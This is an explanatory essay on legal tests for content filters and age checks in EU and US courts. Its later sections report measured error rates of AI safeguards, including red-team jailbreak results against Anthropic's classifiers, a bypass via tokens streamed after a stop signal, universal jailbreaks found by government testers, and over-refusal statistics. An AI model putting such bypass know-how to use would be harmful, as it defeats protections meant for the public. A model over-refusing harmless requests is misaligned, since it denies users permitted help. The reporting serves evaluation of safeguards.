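Three more recent CJEU judgments affect automated moderation, but none set an accuracy standard for it or concerned an AI model's safeguards. In April 2026, the court defined the copyright exception for pastiche in a dispute over a sample from the band Kraftwerk. EMR reports that the exception covers work that differs noticeably from the original but engages with it in a recognisable artistic dialogue, including through sampling. The test is whether someone who knows the original would recognise the dialogue. A matching tool can find the sample but cannot apply that test, so the ruling makes it harder for an upload filter to distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads.

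*Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) pushes platforms towards more blocking. Someone had posted an advertisement on Russmedia's marketplace with a woman's photographs and telephone number, falsely suggesting that she was offering sexual services. The CJEU held that a marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive personal data before it publishes them and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, the marketplace must refuse the advertisement unless the advertiser can show that the person consented or another legal ground applies.

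This reverses the default in *Poland*, where doubtful uploads go online. The CJEU reasoned that the interference can be particularly serious and that a violation is very likely when someone can anonymously post sensitive data about another person. If most such advertisements are abusive, refusing them all wrongs few people. But a platform must screen every advertisement to find them, and Verfassungsblog (2025), a constitutional law site, criticised the judges for demanding comprehensive monitoring without recognising its effect on free expression. Keller's *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* (2026) warned that platforms would have reason to remove far more lawful expression.

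The third judgment, *C-188/24 WebGroup Czech Republic and NKL Associates* (2026), concerns when a platform loses its protection from liability for what users post. According to *Online platform liability and algorithms* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Dreyfus, using an algorithm does not by itself remove the protection. A platform may lose it if its algorithm determines, in the platform's own interest, what people see and in what order. EFF fears that platforms facing this risk will monitor more and remove lawful speech to be safe.

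## Video games, age checks and a weaker test, 2011 to 2026

European judges required filters to be accurate but never asked for an error rate. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court had a measured failure rate of one in five for a voluntary safeguard and decided that this did not justify a law. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld age checks on pornographic websites without deciding whether filters would protect children better.

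### One teenager in five

In 2005 California banned the sale or rental of violent video games to anyone under 18, with a fine of up to $1,000. The ban covered games that let a player kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault the image of a human being and that also met a standard adapted from obscenity law. Parents could still buy the games for their children. Trade groups for game makers and shops sued, pointing to the industry's own safeguard. A ratings board gave each game an age label, and a retail association encouraged shops not to sell games rated M (17 and over) to younger customers without a parent's consent.

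The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, had tested the rating system by sending teenagers into shops alone to try to buy M-rated games. It reported in 2009 that about 20 per cent of them succeeded, a lower rate than for films or music. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, thought the ratings did a great deal to stop minors buying seriously violent games and to help parents judge the games their children brought home. He wrote that filling the remaining "modest gap" could "hardly be a compelling state interest".

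Justice Stephen Breyer also applied strict scrutiny, but he thought the same tests showed that shops were failing to keep M-rated games from teenagers. At one large national chain, nearly half of the teenagers had bought one. Shops had performed far worse in 2004, and Breyer expected them to slip back once the Court removed the threat of a law. He also doubted the parental controls built into game consoles, because people had watched one online guide to bypassing them more than 47,000 times. Those views show interest in bypassing the controls but don't measure how many children succeeded.

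Scalia answered in a footnote that no rule gets full compliance. Selling alcohol to minors had long been illegal, but a 2005 study suggested that about 18 per cent of retailers still sold it to them. Even if a law could reduce sales of violent games further, he wrote, the government has no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point" of progress towards its goal.

The footnote compared a safeguard's real failures with those of a legal ban, which the judges in the COPA litigation never managed to do. If California's law had worked as well as the ban on selling alcohol to minors, the failure rate would have fallen from about 20 per cent to about 18. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is a share of attempted purchases and the second a share of shops, and a shop may fear losing its liquor licence more than a $1,000 fine.

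Scalia's principle also answers part of Breyer's argument in *Ashcroft*, where Breyer asked what a statute would add to filters. Under *Brown*, a statute can add some protection and still fail because it adds too little. Scalia did not say how much it must add. Two percentage points are surely marginal, but the gap at the national chain Breyer cited was close to 50, and a law that closed most of it would have made a substantial difference there.

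The size of the gap a court will tolerate presumably also depends on the harm, as Scalia himself had said in *Sable*. California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors. The studies it relied on found at most small effects, such as children feeling more aggressive or making louder noises for a few minutes after playing. The Court was not convinced that the failures did much damage, so *Brown* does not establish a general rule that a 20 per cent failure rate is acceptable.

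### Texas asks for proof of age

The Texas law in *Free Speech Coalition* dates from 2023 and applies to commercial websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. These sites must check that each visitor is at least 18, using digital identification, a government document or transactional data such as mortgage or employment records.

Judge David Ezra suspended the law that August under strict scrutiny. He found that filters on children's devices, or blocks by internet providers that adults could lift, would restrict adults less and probably protect children better. Foreign sites could ignore Texas's age checks, and the law exempted search engines, which can show a child sexual images without any check. A filter on the child's device could block material from both. Like Justice Kennedy in 2004, Ezra relied more on what filters could cover than on how often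 they erred. He gave no figure for how often any filter on sale in 2023 missed sexual material. By then many children went online by phone, a device the COPA trial had barely considered.

The federal appeals court for Texas restored the age checks in 2024. It applied rational-basis review, relying on *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a shopkeeper who sold pornographic magazines to a 16-year-old. The judges said *Ashcroft* did not require strict scrutiny because the government had not contested that test there, so the justices never had to decide whether it was the right one. On this view, Ezra's findings about filters would not affect the outcome even if they were entirely correct.

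### Why the Supreme Court chose the middle test

The Supreme Court upheld the law in June 2025 by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that a state may keep this material from children because it is obscene for them, and that this power includes the ordinary way of enforcing it, which is to ask for proof of age. Adults have a right to see the material, and proving their age burdens that right, so rational-basis review did not apply. But Thomas wrote that adults have "no First Amendment right to avoid age verification", so the burden on them was only incidental to a restriction on children.

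He was also concerned that applying strict scrutiny to Texas's law would endanger older laws. States have long required shops to check the age of people who buy pornography, and few people doubted that states could do this. But laws almost never survive strict scrutiny, so those requirements would have been at risk too.

*Ashcroft* was the obvious obstacle, since the Court had applied strict scrutiny to COPA, which also relied on age checks. Thomas answered that COPA had offered age checks only as a defence to a criminal charge. He therefore treated COPA as a ban on speech to adults as well as children, whereas the Texas law only requires a check. He added that the internet had changed. In 1999 only two in five American households had internet access, nearly all through a desktop or laptop computer. By 2024, 95 per cent of teenagers had access to a smartphone.

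The difference between a defence and a requirement matters to a publisher who risks prosecution, but much less to an adult visitor, who meets the same request for identification under either law. The change in technology that the smartphone argument relies on is also a reason to gather new evidence about filters, as the Court ordered in 2004, when its facts were only five years old.

### Why filters no longer had to be beaten

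Intermediate scrutiny limits how much a law may burden speech and requires that the government would achieve its aim less effectively without the law. The challengers argued that Texas should have encouraged filters instead. Thomas answered that Texas did not have to choose the least restrictive means, so he could uphold the law even if filters would work just as well.

In the invented example, the statute alone keeps 60 of every 100 harmful items from children, filters alone keep out 80, and the two together keep out 90. The statute fails strict scrutiny because filters alone keep out more than the statute alone. Under intermediate scrutiny, courts ask whether children would be worse off without the statute, and they would be, because protection would fall from 90 to 80. Breyer urged this comparison in his *Ashcroft* dissent, and it is now effectively the law for pornography sites.

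Evidence about filters still has some use under the middle test. If nearly every child's device had a filter that caught nearly everything, a statute would add almost nothing, and a challenger could argue that it did not materially advance the state's interest. But the challenger would have to prove that filters were both nearly perfect and almost universally used, which is far harder than proving that a filter works better than an age check. In the COPA litigation, the best survey had found filters in only 54 per cent of homes.

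### Kagan's dissent

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the ordinary rules required strict scrutiny of the Texas law. The law singles out speech by its content and makes it harder for adults to see, though they have a constitutional right to see much of it. The Court had applied strict scrutiny to the same basic problem four times, in *Sable*, *Reno*, *Playboy* and *Ashcroft*, and each time it had asked whether the government could protect children while restricting adults less.

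She rejected the claim that COPA was a different kind of law. Like a website under the Texas law, a publisher under COPA could avoid punishment by checking ages. She also thought "incidental" was the wrong word for the burden, because courts normally use it for laws aimed at conduct that happen to restrict some speech, and Texas had aimed at speech.

She also described the burden differently. A shop assistant glances at a driving licence and hands it back, whereas an adult who proves their age online gives a website information about who they are and what they watch. The operator might sell that information, lose it to hackers or have to produce it in a court case. Some adults will stay away for that reason, whereas a filter on a child's device doesn't require adults to give up that information.

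Kagan agreed that the state's interest was compelling and thought the Texas law might well survive strict scrutiny, if Texas could show that nothing less burdensome would work as well. If a less burdensome option would work as well, she saw no reason to let Texas choose the more burdensome one. Under her approach, courts would have had to test Ezra's findings about filters properly, using evidence from both sides about products in current use.

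Kagan has the better reading of the precedents. A state could defend age checks in shops under strict scrutiny by pointing out that no filter exists for a magazine, so Thomas's worry about those checks is less persuasive than it looks. But the majority's approach avoids a drawback of the older one, which kept COPA suspended for ten years while the courts argued about filters.

### The rulings that followed

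*Free Speech Coalition* concerned material that children have no right to see. *Brown* still governs speech that they have a right to see, and social media and app stores carry a great deal of it. *Free Speech Coalition* therefore did not settle which test applies when a state requires age checks or a parent's consent for those services, and lower courts have since reached very different answers.

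| Law | First Amendment test | Evidence on filters or parental controls | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, social media accounts (2023 and March 2025) | Intermediate, then strict | The judge noted that parents had many tools | Slight; the law fitted the harms poorly |
| Texas, app stores (December 2025) | Strict; intermediate in the alternative | The judge named voluntary filters and app blockers but gave no data | Slight; the law also failed without them |
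| Ohio, social media accounts (June 2026) | Strict, for two of three judges | NetChoice listed existing tools; there was no expert evidence | The lead judge rejected them as a substitute |
| Texas, social media content and age checks (July 2026) | None applied afresh; *Free Speech Coalition* controlled the age checks | Forecasts that platforms would overblock | The forecasts were too weak to establish a right to sue |
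| California, personalised feeds (August 2026) | None | The judge did not weigh any as an alternative | None |

### Two laws that failed under either test

The Texas App Store Accountability Act extended age checks from pornography to almost every app. It required app stores to verify the age of everyone in Texas and to get a parent's consent for each download or purchase by a minor. In *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2025), Judge Robert Pitman of the Western District of Texas compared this to making bookshops check ages at the door, and suspended the Act nine days before it was due to take effect.

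Pitman applied strict scrutiny because the Act exempted some apps by subject, including ones for emergency services and university entrance tests, and because Texas meant to shield minors from speech it considered harmful. Quoting an appeals court's ruling on a Californian law, he then said that Texas could have encouraged companies to offer "voluntary content filters or application blockers" and taught families to use them. He cited no evidence that such tools work on the apps in question, and he did not need to, because Texas had the burden of proving that they would not work.

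The filters were also a small part of Pitman's reasoning. The Act covered dictionary and weather apps, though Texas had no evidence that they harm teenagers. It also covered meditation, fitness and therapy apps, which might help them. At the hearing, Texas acknowledged that it could have targeted apps with proven addictive qualities. It suggested that Pitman strike only the exemptions, so that the rest of the Act would face intermediate scrutiny. He replied that the Act would fail that test too, since Texas had offered no evidence connecting the Act's aims to its methods.

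Arkansas had a similar experience with a law that required age checks and parental consent for social media accounts. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged it. In August 2023 Judge Timothy Brooks leaned towards strict scrutiny but applied the intermediate test that Arkansas had asked for, and still suspended the law. In March 2025 he applied strict scrutiny and blocked it permanently. He accepted that "unfettered social media access can and does harm minors", a remark that the dissenting judge quoted in the Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026). But he objected that Arkansas had not aimed the law at the harms it described. In his 2023 reasoning, he mentioned parents' tools only as background.

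### Ohio: one test, one record, two answers

Ohio requires social media companies to get a parent's consent before a child under 16 opens an account, and to show the parent a list of the service's moderation features. A trial judge blocked the law in April 2025. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision by two votes to one, but the two judges in the majority had different reasons.

Judges Eric Clay and Kevin Ritz both applied strict scrutiny, but Clay thought the law survived and Ritz thought it failed. Judge Alice Batchelder doubted that strict scrutiny was the right test and did not decide whether the law survived it, because she thought NetChoice had not done the preliminary work that a facial challenge requires. Ohio therefore won even though only one of the three judges found that its law passed strict scrutiny.

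NetChoice had argued that Ohio could instead tell parents about the "many existing private tools" for supervising children online. Clay sensibly doubted this, because children can get online in many ways, often anonymously, and parents cannot set controls on a platform they have never heard of. A consent rule alerts the parent before the child has an account.

Clay had no figures to support these reasons. The parties had agreed to skip discovery, the stage at which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, and to call no experts. The record did contain figures on harm. One study followed Facebook's spread from college to college and found a 9 per cent rise in depression and a 12 per cent rise in anxiety. Clay cited nothing comparable on how many parents use controls or how much difference the controls make.

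He also counted children's ability to evade supervision against the parental tools but not against the Act. Yet Ohio's lawyer had told the trial judge that the Act was a "self-reporting statute", meaning that the company does not have to check a child's claim to be old enough. A child who can hide an account from a watchful parent can presumably also type in a false date of birth. Ritz added that a parent need consent only once, after which the child can use the site with no further oversight. Controls that limit time or content keep working until the parent turns them off.

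In *Playboy* and *Ashcroft*, gaps in the evidence counted against the government, but Clay repeatedly counted them against the challenger. He noted that NetChoice had produced no evidence that other media harm children in the same way, and he concluded that it "has not shown" a violation of its members' rights. The challenger in a facial challenge must show how many of the law's applications are invalid, but the state must still prove that milder measures would work less well. Clay also wrote that attacks on Ohio's evidence of harm could at most create a factual dispute. Such a dispute would normally call for a trial, but the court ordered judgment for Ohio.

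The two judges also disagreed about *Brown*. Clay thought Ohio's evidence of harm was much better than California's, since it came partly from the U.S. Surgeon General and linked social media to depression and poor body image. If he is right, a gap in protection that was tolerable for video games might not be tolerable for social media. Ritz answered that the justices in *Brown* had assumed a serious social problem and still rejected a law whose restriction could be lifted with one parent's permission. He also quoted a Virginia ruling that strict scrutiny depends on whether there are less restrictive alternatives, not on whether the law would be effective. That view is too simple, because a judge cannot compare an alternative with the law without some idea of how well the law works.

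Jacqueline So (2026) reported in *Split Cincinnati court rules to reinstate Ohio law on parental consent* that NetChoice planned to appeal. In *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, Calvert (2026) called the ruling an unusual setback for the group. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has written that a similar Mississippi law is probably unconstitutional, though he agreed with the Supreme Court's 2025 decision to let the state enforce it for the time being.

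### Two rulings that never reached the filters

A second Texas law, House Bill 18, required social media companies to filter out material that "promotes, glorifies, or facilitates" suicide, eating disorders, drug abuse and bullying, among other things, for users they knew were minors. As with library filters, the safeguard was itself the restriction, so the main complaint was overblocking. Pitman, again the trial judge, had blocked this requirement under strict scrutiny.

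The Fifth Circuit's *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026) dealt with two lawsuits against the law. The plaintiffs in one were a student group, a 16-year-old, an advertising firm and a man who posts about living with bipolar disorder. They feared that platforms would block helpful posts along with harmful ones. Because the law regulated the platforms and not them, they had to show a substantial risk that it would cause at least one platform to block something of theirs. Their best evidence was a statement from a YouTube executive that the company "may need" to take an overinclusive approach, and might have to withhold from known minors everything that mentioned self-harm. The judges replied that this statement about what YouTube might do was weak evidence of what it was likely to do. They held that these plaintiffs had no standing, meaning no right to bring this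 part of the case, but left open the possibility of trying again with better evidence.

An overblocking rate might have filled that gap. Suppose a platform's filter, set to comply with the law, wrongly blocked 2 per cent of lawful posts about mental health. Someone who published 200 such posts would have about a 98 per cent chance of losing at least one, if the errors were independent. Even a low overblocking rate could therefore be strong evidence of a risk to a particular speaker.

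The other lawsuit, by NetChoice and a second trade association, succeeded on grounds other than the First Amendment. The Fifth Circuit held that the filtering duty conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that prevents states from treating platforms as the publishers of what their users post. Judge James Ho disagreed, pointing out that Texas required only reasonable steps to keep harmful posts from children and did not punish a platform for every such post that got through. The majority thought this made no difference because the duty still required platforms to monitor and remove other people's speech.

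House Bill 18 also required age checks on sites with a large share of sexual material. Pitman had blocked this requirement under strict scrutiny in February 2025, four months before *Free Speech Coalition*. On appeal, the challengers conceded that the Supreme Court's decision had defeated their argument, and the judges lifted that part of his order.

California's law on "addictive feeds" did not reach any test either. It forbids platforms to show minors a feed selected using their personal data unless a parent consents. Its parental controls include a default limit of one hour a day on such feeds and an option to turn off personalization. Meta, TikTok and Google each challenged the law on behalf of their own services.

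In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bonta* (2026), Judge Edward Davila of the Northern District of California refused to suspend the law. The government has to justify a law only after a challenger makes a plausible case that it touches expression, and Davila found that the companies had not done so. He reasoned that their written rules against hate speech or nudity express a view, but a feed that predicts what a user will watch reflects that user's own interests. Because California did not have to justify the law, he never compared it with other parental tools.

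Davila noted that the platforms' own rules condemn content encouraging self-harm, yet their recommendation systems may promote it anyway. He used this to support the view that the feeds did not express the companies' judgement, although in an ordinary tailoring argument it would be evidence of underblocking. The order is preliminary, and Davila left open whether a fuller record would lead to a different result.

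### Does the test matter more than the evidence?

The age-check rule in House Bill 18 most clearly suggests that the choice of legal test can matter more than the evidence about filters. The rule failed strict scrutiny but was revived when the Supreme Court chose a weaker test, although nobody had produced new evidence about filters in between. California's feeds law also supports this view, because a court that applies no test doesn't need to compare the law with filters, however good the data.

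The Arkansas and app-store rulings count against the claim. Brooks reached the same result under two different tests, and Pitman said his result would also have been the same under either. In both cases the states had drawn their laws too broadly for the harms they described, and a law that broad fails either test. The Ohio case also counts against the claim, because Clay and Ritz applied the same test to the same record and disagreed.

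The claim is therefore right about evidence on filters but wrong about evidence in general. Proof of harm, and of a connection between the harm and the law, matters under both of the stricter tests. Texas had no such proof for weather apps and lost, while Ohio had the Surgeon General's report and won Clay's vote. Evidence that a filter works as well as the law does can decide a case only under strict scrutiny. Even there, the result also depends on how the judge treats missing evidence, which Pitman held against the state and Clay held against the companies.

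We can learn little from these cases about how much weight courts would give good data on parental controls, because the parties presented so little of it. The evidence in *Brown* suggests a way to collect some. The FTC sent teenagers into shops and counted how many were able to buy a game. A party in the Ohio case could have recruited 14-year-olds, with their parents' permission, and asked half to try to open an account on a phone with parental controls and the other half to try to get past the state's consent rule.

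## Measured error rates of AI safeguards, 2025 and 2026

The judges in the age-check cases had almost no data on how well parental controls work, but AI developers publish a good deal about their own safeguards. They often measure two errors, answering dangerous questions and refusing harmless ones such as homework questions, because the first is a liability and the second loses customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed figures, though it has an obvious interest in how they look.

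### How developers build and test the safeguards

Refusal training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make it more likely to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The developer trains it on requests of both kinds, with responses that people or other models have written or ranked. A refusal ranks highest for a request to make nerve gas, for example, and a helpful answer for a question about household bleach. To test the result, the developer tries new requests and counts the harmful ones the model answers and the harmless ones it refuses.

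A developer can also influence refusals through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation.

Classifiers work outside the model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built a pair of them:

1. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. It allowed explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, and forbade help with acquiring restricted chemicals.
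2. A language model without refusal training wrote requests and answers on both sides of that line.
3. Software translated and reworded these examples and added simulated jailbreaks, to make the collection more varied.
4. The researchers trained one classifier to judge the user's request and another to judge the model's answer while the model was still writing it.
5. They set a threshold for each. A score above the threshold blocks the request or cuts the answer off partway.

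Developers measure misses with red teamers (people paid to break the safeguard), automated attackers, and stored collections of jailbreak attempts. They measure overblocking with harmless test questions or a sample of real traffic.

### From 86 per cent to under 5

In their main automated test, Sharma and colleagues used 5,681 jailbreak attempts aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. The attempts used methods absent from the classifiers' training examples, and the researchers had discarded any that failed against a model with no safeguards. A grading model counted an attempt as successful if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted model's answers, including at least two harmful topics.

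When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had only refusal training, 86 per cent of the attempts succeeded. Adding the classifiers reduced that to under 5 per cent.

The researchers then ran the classifiers on 5,000 real conversations from claude.ai, the company's chat service. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. The researchers treated these extra refusals as false positives, which is reasonable because so few people ask a chatbot about chemical weapons.

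The success rate may look slightly better than it would against fresh attacks, because the researchers chose thresholds that caught as many attempts as possible in their jailbreak collection while keeping false positives under set limits. The 0.38-point figure applies to a narrow list of forbidden subjects. When the researchers used the same method with a list that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74 per cent, more than four times as high.

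### What the paid attackers found

Anthropic had earlier invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most of the dangerous questions in a field. To win the full sum, a participant had to get answers to ten questions, each at least half as detailed as an unrestricted model's answer. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the attacks. None of the 113 reports they submitted succeeded on all ten questions, although nine succeeded on more than six.

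The result is impressive, but the prototype was impractical because it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on claude.ai. The test also exposed a fault outside the classifiers. One report appeared to show that they had been bypassed, but the software had kept sending up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after a classifier's signal to stop. A classifier's error rate on a test set would never reveal such a fault, which matters as much to the public as a classifier's errors do.

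In the same study, refusal training alone let through harmful answers to about 14 per cent of a sample of the red teamers' messages. In the automated test, it let through 86 per cent, even though the model was nearly the same.

The 14 and 86 per cent failure rates differ mostly because they have different denominators. Many of the red teamers' messages had drifted away from anything harmful, so even a model with no safeguards gave a harmful answer to only about 16 per cent of them. With refusal training, the figure was 14 per cent of all messages, or about seven in eight of those that could have done damage, which is close to the other test's 86 per cent. The prototype's two classifiers reduced it to 0.5 per cent of all messages, or about 3 per cent of the dangerous ones. A lawyer could therefore accurately quote either 14 or 86 per cent as the failure rate of refusal training.

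### The next generation

Anthropic's researchers kept attacking the older design, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 high-risk flaws in a version of it with a low refusal rate. A flaw counted as high-risk if one method got harmful answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. Four of the methods worked on all eight questions, and red teamers needed 27 hours on average to find one. The earlier finding that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak applied to one prototype and one group of attackers.

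Cunningham and colleagues then built three replacements. The first checks each answer together with its question, because some harmful answers look harmless on their own. The second saves money by screening every exchange with a cheap classifier and passing suspicious ones to a better classifier. The third uses a "probe" as its first stage, which is a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity as it writes. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage.

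| System | Red teamers' queries | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last row shows the system Anthropic considered ready for general use. Red teamers found one high-risk flaw in it and no universal jailbreak in about 1,736 hours of testing. The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic (December 2025 to January 2026) in which the classifiers scored conversations without blocking them.

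The evidence that the newer design is harder to break than the older one is weaker than it appears in the table. If both had flaws at the same rate, red teamers sending 198,000 queries to the newer design would find 3.7 on average, but they would still have about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The fall in refusals is also smaller than it appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the newer design's rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent reported in 2025, but they measured the older design's rate themselves at 0.073 per cent, which is the closer comparison.

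Red-team testing can miss serious weaknesses. Paid testers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without a probe, but more expert testers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### One million requests

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. That proportion is invented, because a developer cannot count the harmful requests it misses. Suppose also that the classifiers catch 95.6 per cent of the harmful requests, consistent with the 2025 result of over 95 per cent, and refuse 0.38 per cent of the harmless ones.

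| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 96 | 4 |
| 999,900 harmless requests | 3,800 | 996,100 |

About 40 harmless requests are blocked for every harmful one, so roughly 97.5 per cent of blocks are mistakes. The same base-rate effect made most of SurfWatch's blocks wrongful, but it is stronger here because the harm is rarer. If one request in a thousand were harmful, the share of wrongful blocks would fall to 80 per cent.

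The newer system does better, but at a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent it would still block 500 of the million requests. Even if it caught all 100 harmful ones, 400 of those 500 blocks would be mistakes.

Some users also encounter more errors than others. Sharma and colleagues noticed a larger rise in false positives on questions about chemistry, so a chemistry student will have harmless questions blocked far more often than someone planning a holiday. An average over all traffic hides this difference, as it did with library filters.

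The significance of the four missed requests is harder to judge. Making a chemical weapon takes many steps, and someone without training needs reliable help with most of them. If an attacker had a 60 per cent chance of a full answer at each of ten independent steps, they would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of getting all ten. Sharma and colleagues used a similar model, which they call illustrative, to argue that classifiers could cut the help available to an attacker by several orders of magnitude. The argument weakens if the attacker can keep retrying each step. It doesn't apply to a fake nude photograph, because a single successful request causes the full harm.

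### Refusal training in current models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September, reports both kinds of error for refusal training. A system card is a developer's document on a model's abilities and risks. The company tested requests in 16 subject areas and seven languages, with the classifiers switched off. It tested each model without a system prompt, as a business buying direct access might use it, and with claude.ai's system prompt.

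| | Harmful requests: no system prompt | Harmful requests: claude.ai | Harmless requests: no system prompt | Harmless requests: claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the figure measures | Share given harmful help | Share given harmful help | Share refused | Share refused |
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
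| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

For every model, adding the instructions reduced the misses and increased the over-refusals. Without them, Fable 5.1 missed eleven times as many harmful requests, even though its weights were the same. But on claude.ai, Fable 5.1 made fewer errors of both kinds than Sonnet 5, much as SafeEyes had beaten MSN's filter on both counts. Newer models are not always better. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 had the highest miss rate of the four models. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but refused more legitimate ones.

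These tests used plain requests rather than jailbreaks, so the low miss rates are weak evidence of how the safeguards would perform against determined attackers. Longer conversations were harder. In the child-safety tests, another Claude model played a user, following a script written by policy experts. Fable 5.1 behaved properly throughout 84 per cent of these conversations without a system prompt and 100 per cent with the claude.ai system prompt. On single requests in the same area, it gave harmless responses at least 99.9 per cent of the time with or without the system prompt.

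The 100 per cent figure is encouraging but should not be generalised too far. Simulated users are more predictable than real teenagers, and claude.ai is open only to adults. A company that builds a homework helper on the same model writes its own system prompt, so its results could fall nearer to either end of that range. Fable 5.1 also produces only text, so none of its figures apply to image generators.

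### What counts as a refusal

Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 without a system prompt came from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then add related practical detail. In one test, it declined to give an injection dose but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic graded such answers strictly, counting many as harmful even when they discouraged drug use. A public health worker might consider some of them good.

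*RefusalBench* (2026) would probably score the same behaviour differently. It measures over-refusal in 19 models with 141 prompts about biological research. For 15 separate prompts that every model should refuse, a program scans the first 600 characters of each response for strong refusal phrases. A response that opens with a refusal and then gives the forbidden detail could therefore count as a refusal. The program also counts an empty response as a refusal, though a technical fault might have caused it.

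Those 15 prompts test whether a model with few over-refusals is just answering everything. Each model gets five tries at each prompt, and a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95 per cent of them. Because the set is small, a model that refuses 14 prompts every time and always answers the fifteenth scores 93 per cent and fails. The test can catch a model that has no safeguards, but it cannot reliably distinguish a 2 per cent miss rate from a 6 per cent one.

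Other researchers combine the two errors in one score. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares ways of training six smaller models to refuse. One method, SafeChain, reduced refusals of harmless requests but gave limited protection against harmful ones. Another, R2D, refused most harmful requests but often refused many more harmless ones. The paper's own method balanced the two errors better but still refused some harmless requests.

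The ranking relies on the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of refusals that were correct. The second share is subject to the same base-rate effect. If a model refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests and 5 per cent of harmless ones, 95 per cent of its refusals are correct in a test with equal numbers of each, but only about 0.2 per cent would be correct in the million requests above. F1 scores can help a developer choose between training methods, but they do not predict how a model will perform in public use.

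### Attackers retry, learn and share

A jailbreak success rate is much less stable than a web filter's miss rate, because someone whose jailbreak fails can change it and try again. The pornographic pages that Philip Stark sampled did not change in response to being blocked by a filter.

Retrying alone makes an attacker much more likely to succeed. If 4.4 per cent of attempts succeed and each is independent, the chance of at least one success is 36 per cent in ten attempts and 90 per cent in fifty. Real attempts are not independent. This calculation can overstate the danger, because repeating a message that a classifier recognises may never work, or understate it, because attackers learn from each failure.

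Anthropic has an automated test in which the attacker can learn from blocked attempts. An attacking model can make up to 400 calls to the protected model, receives feedback on which were blocked, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. An attack counts as a success only if software confirms that it achieved a stated goal, such as encrypting a victim's files on an isolated computer. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5 on this test. This result is more informative than a pass rate on stored prompts, although an automated attacker is limited to the methods its developers gave it.

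The company also hired outside testers to attack Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working attack from the model alone. Its testers did get a complete attack in four sessions, but they needed a second, less capable model for the critical steps. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 that had both good and bad uses. The attacker got useful information on two questions, both from the second group.

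Anthropic's policy allowed each individual answer its model gave in the four sessions, so its classifiers made no error under that policy. The sessions count as failures only if a safeguard is also supposed to prevent the finished attack.

Official testers generally measure how long it takes to break a safeguard, not how often attempts succeed. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Finding them was getting harder, at least for some models and subjects. For biological misuse, the expert time required rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours across several generations of models. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute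 gives clearest picture yet*, adds that protection still varies between companies, so Anthropic's results cannot be generalized to the rest of the industry.

When one jailbreak works on many tasks, the time needed to find it is a better measure than a success rate, but it reflects only the first person's effort. An expert might spend 30 hours finding a universal jailbreak and then post it online, where others could copy it in a minute. Anthropic accounts for this when it grades a jailbreak's severity by considering how easily others could obtain it, along with how much it helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, and how easily someone could turn it into a real attack. The company had found no jailbreak of "critical" severity for Fable 5.1.

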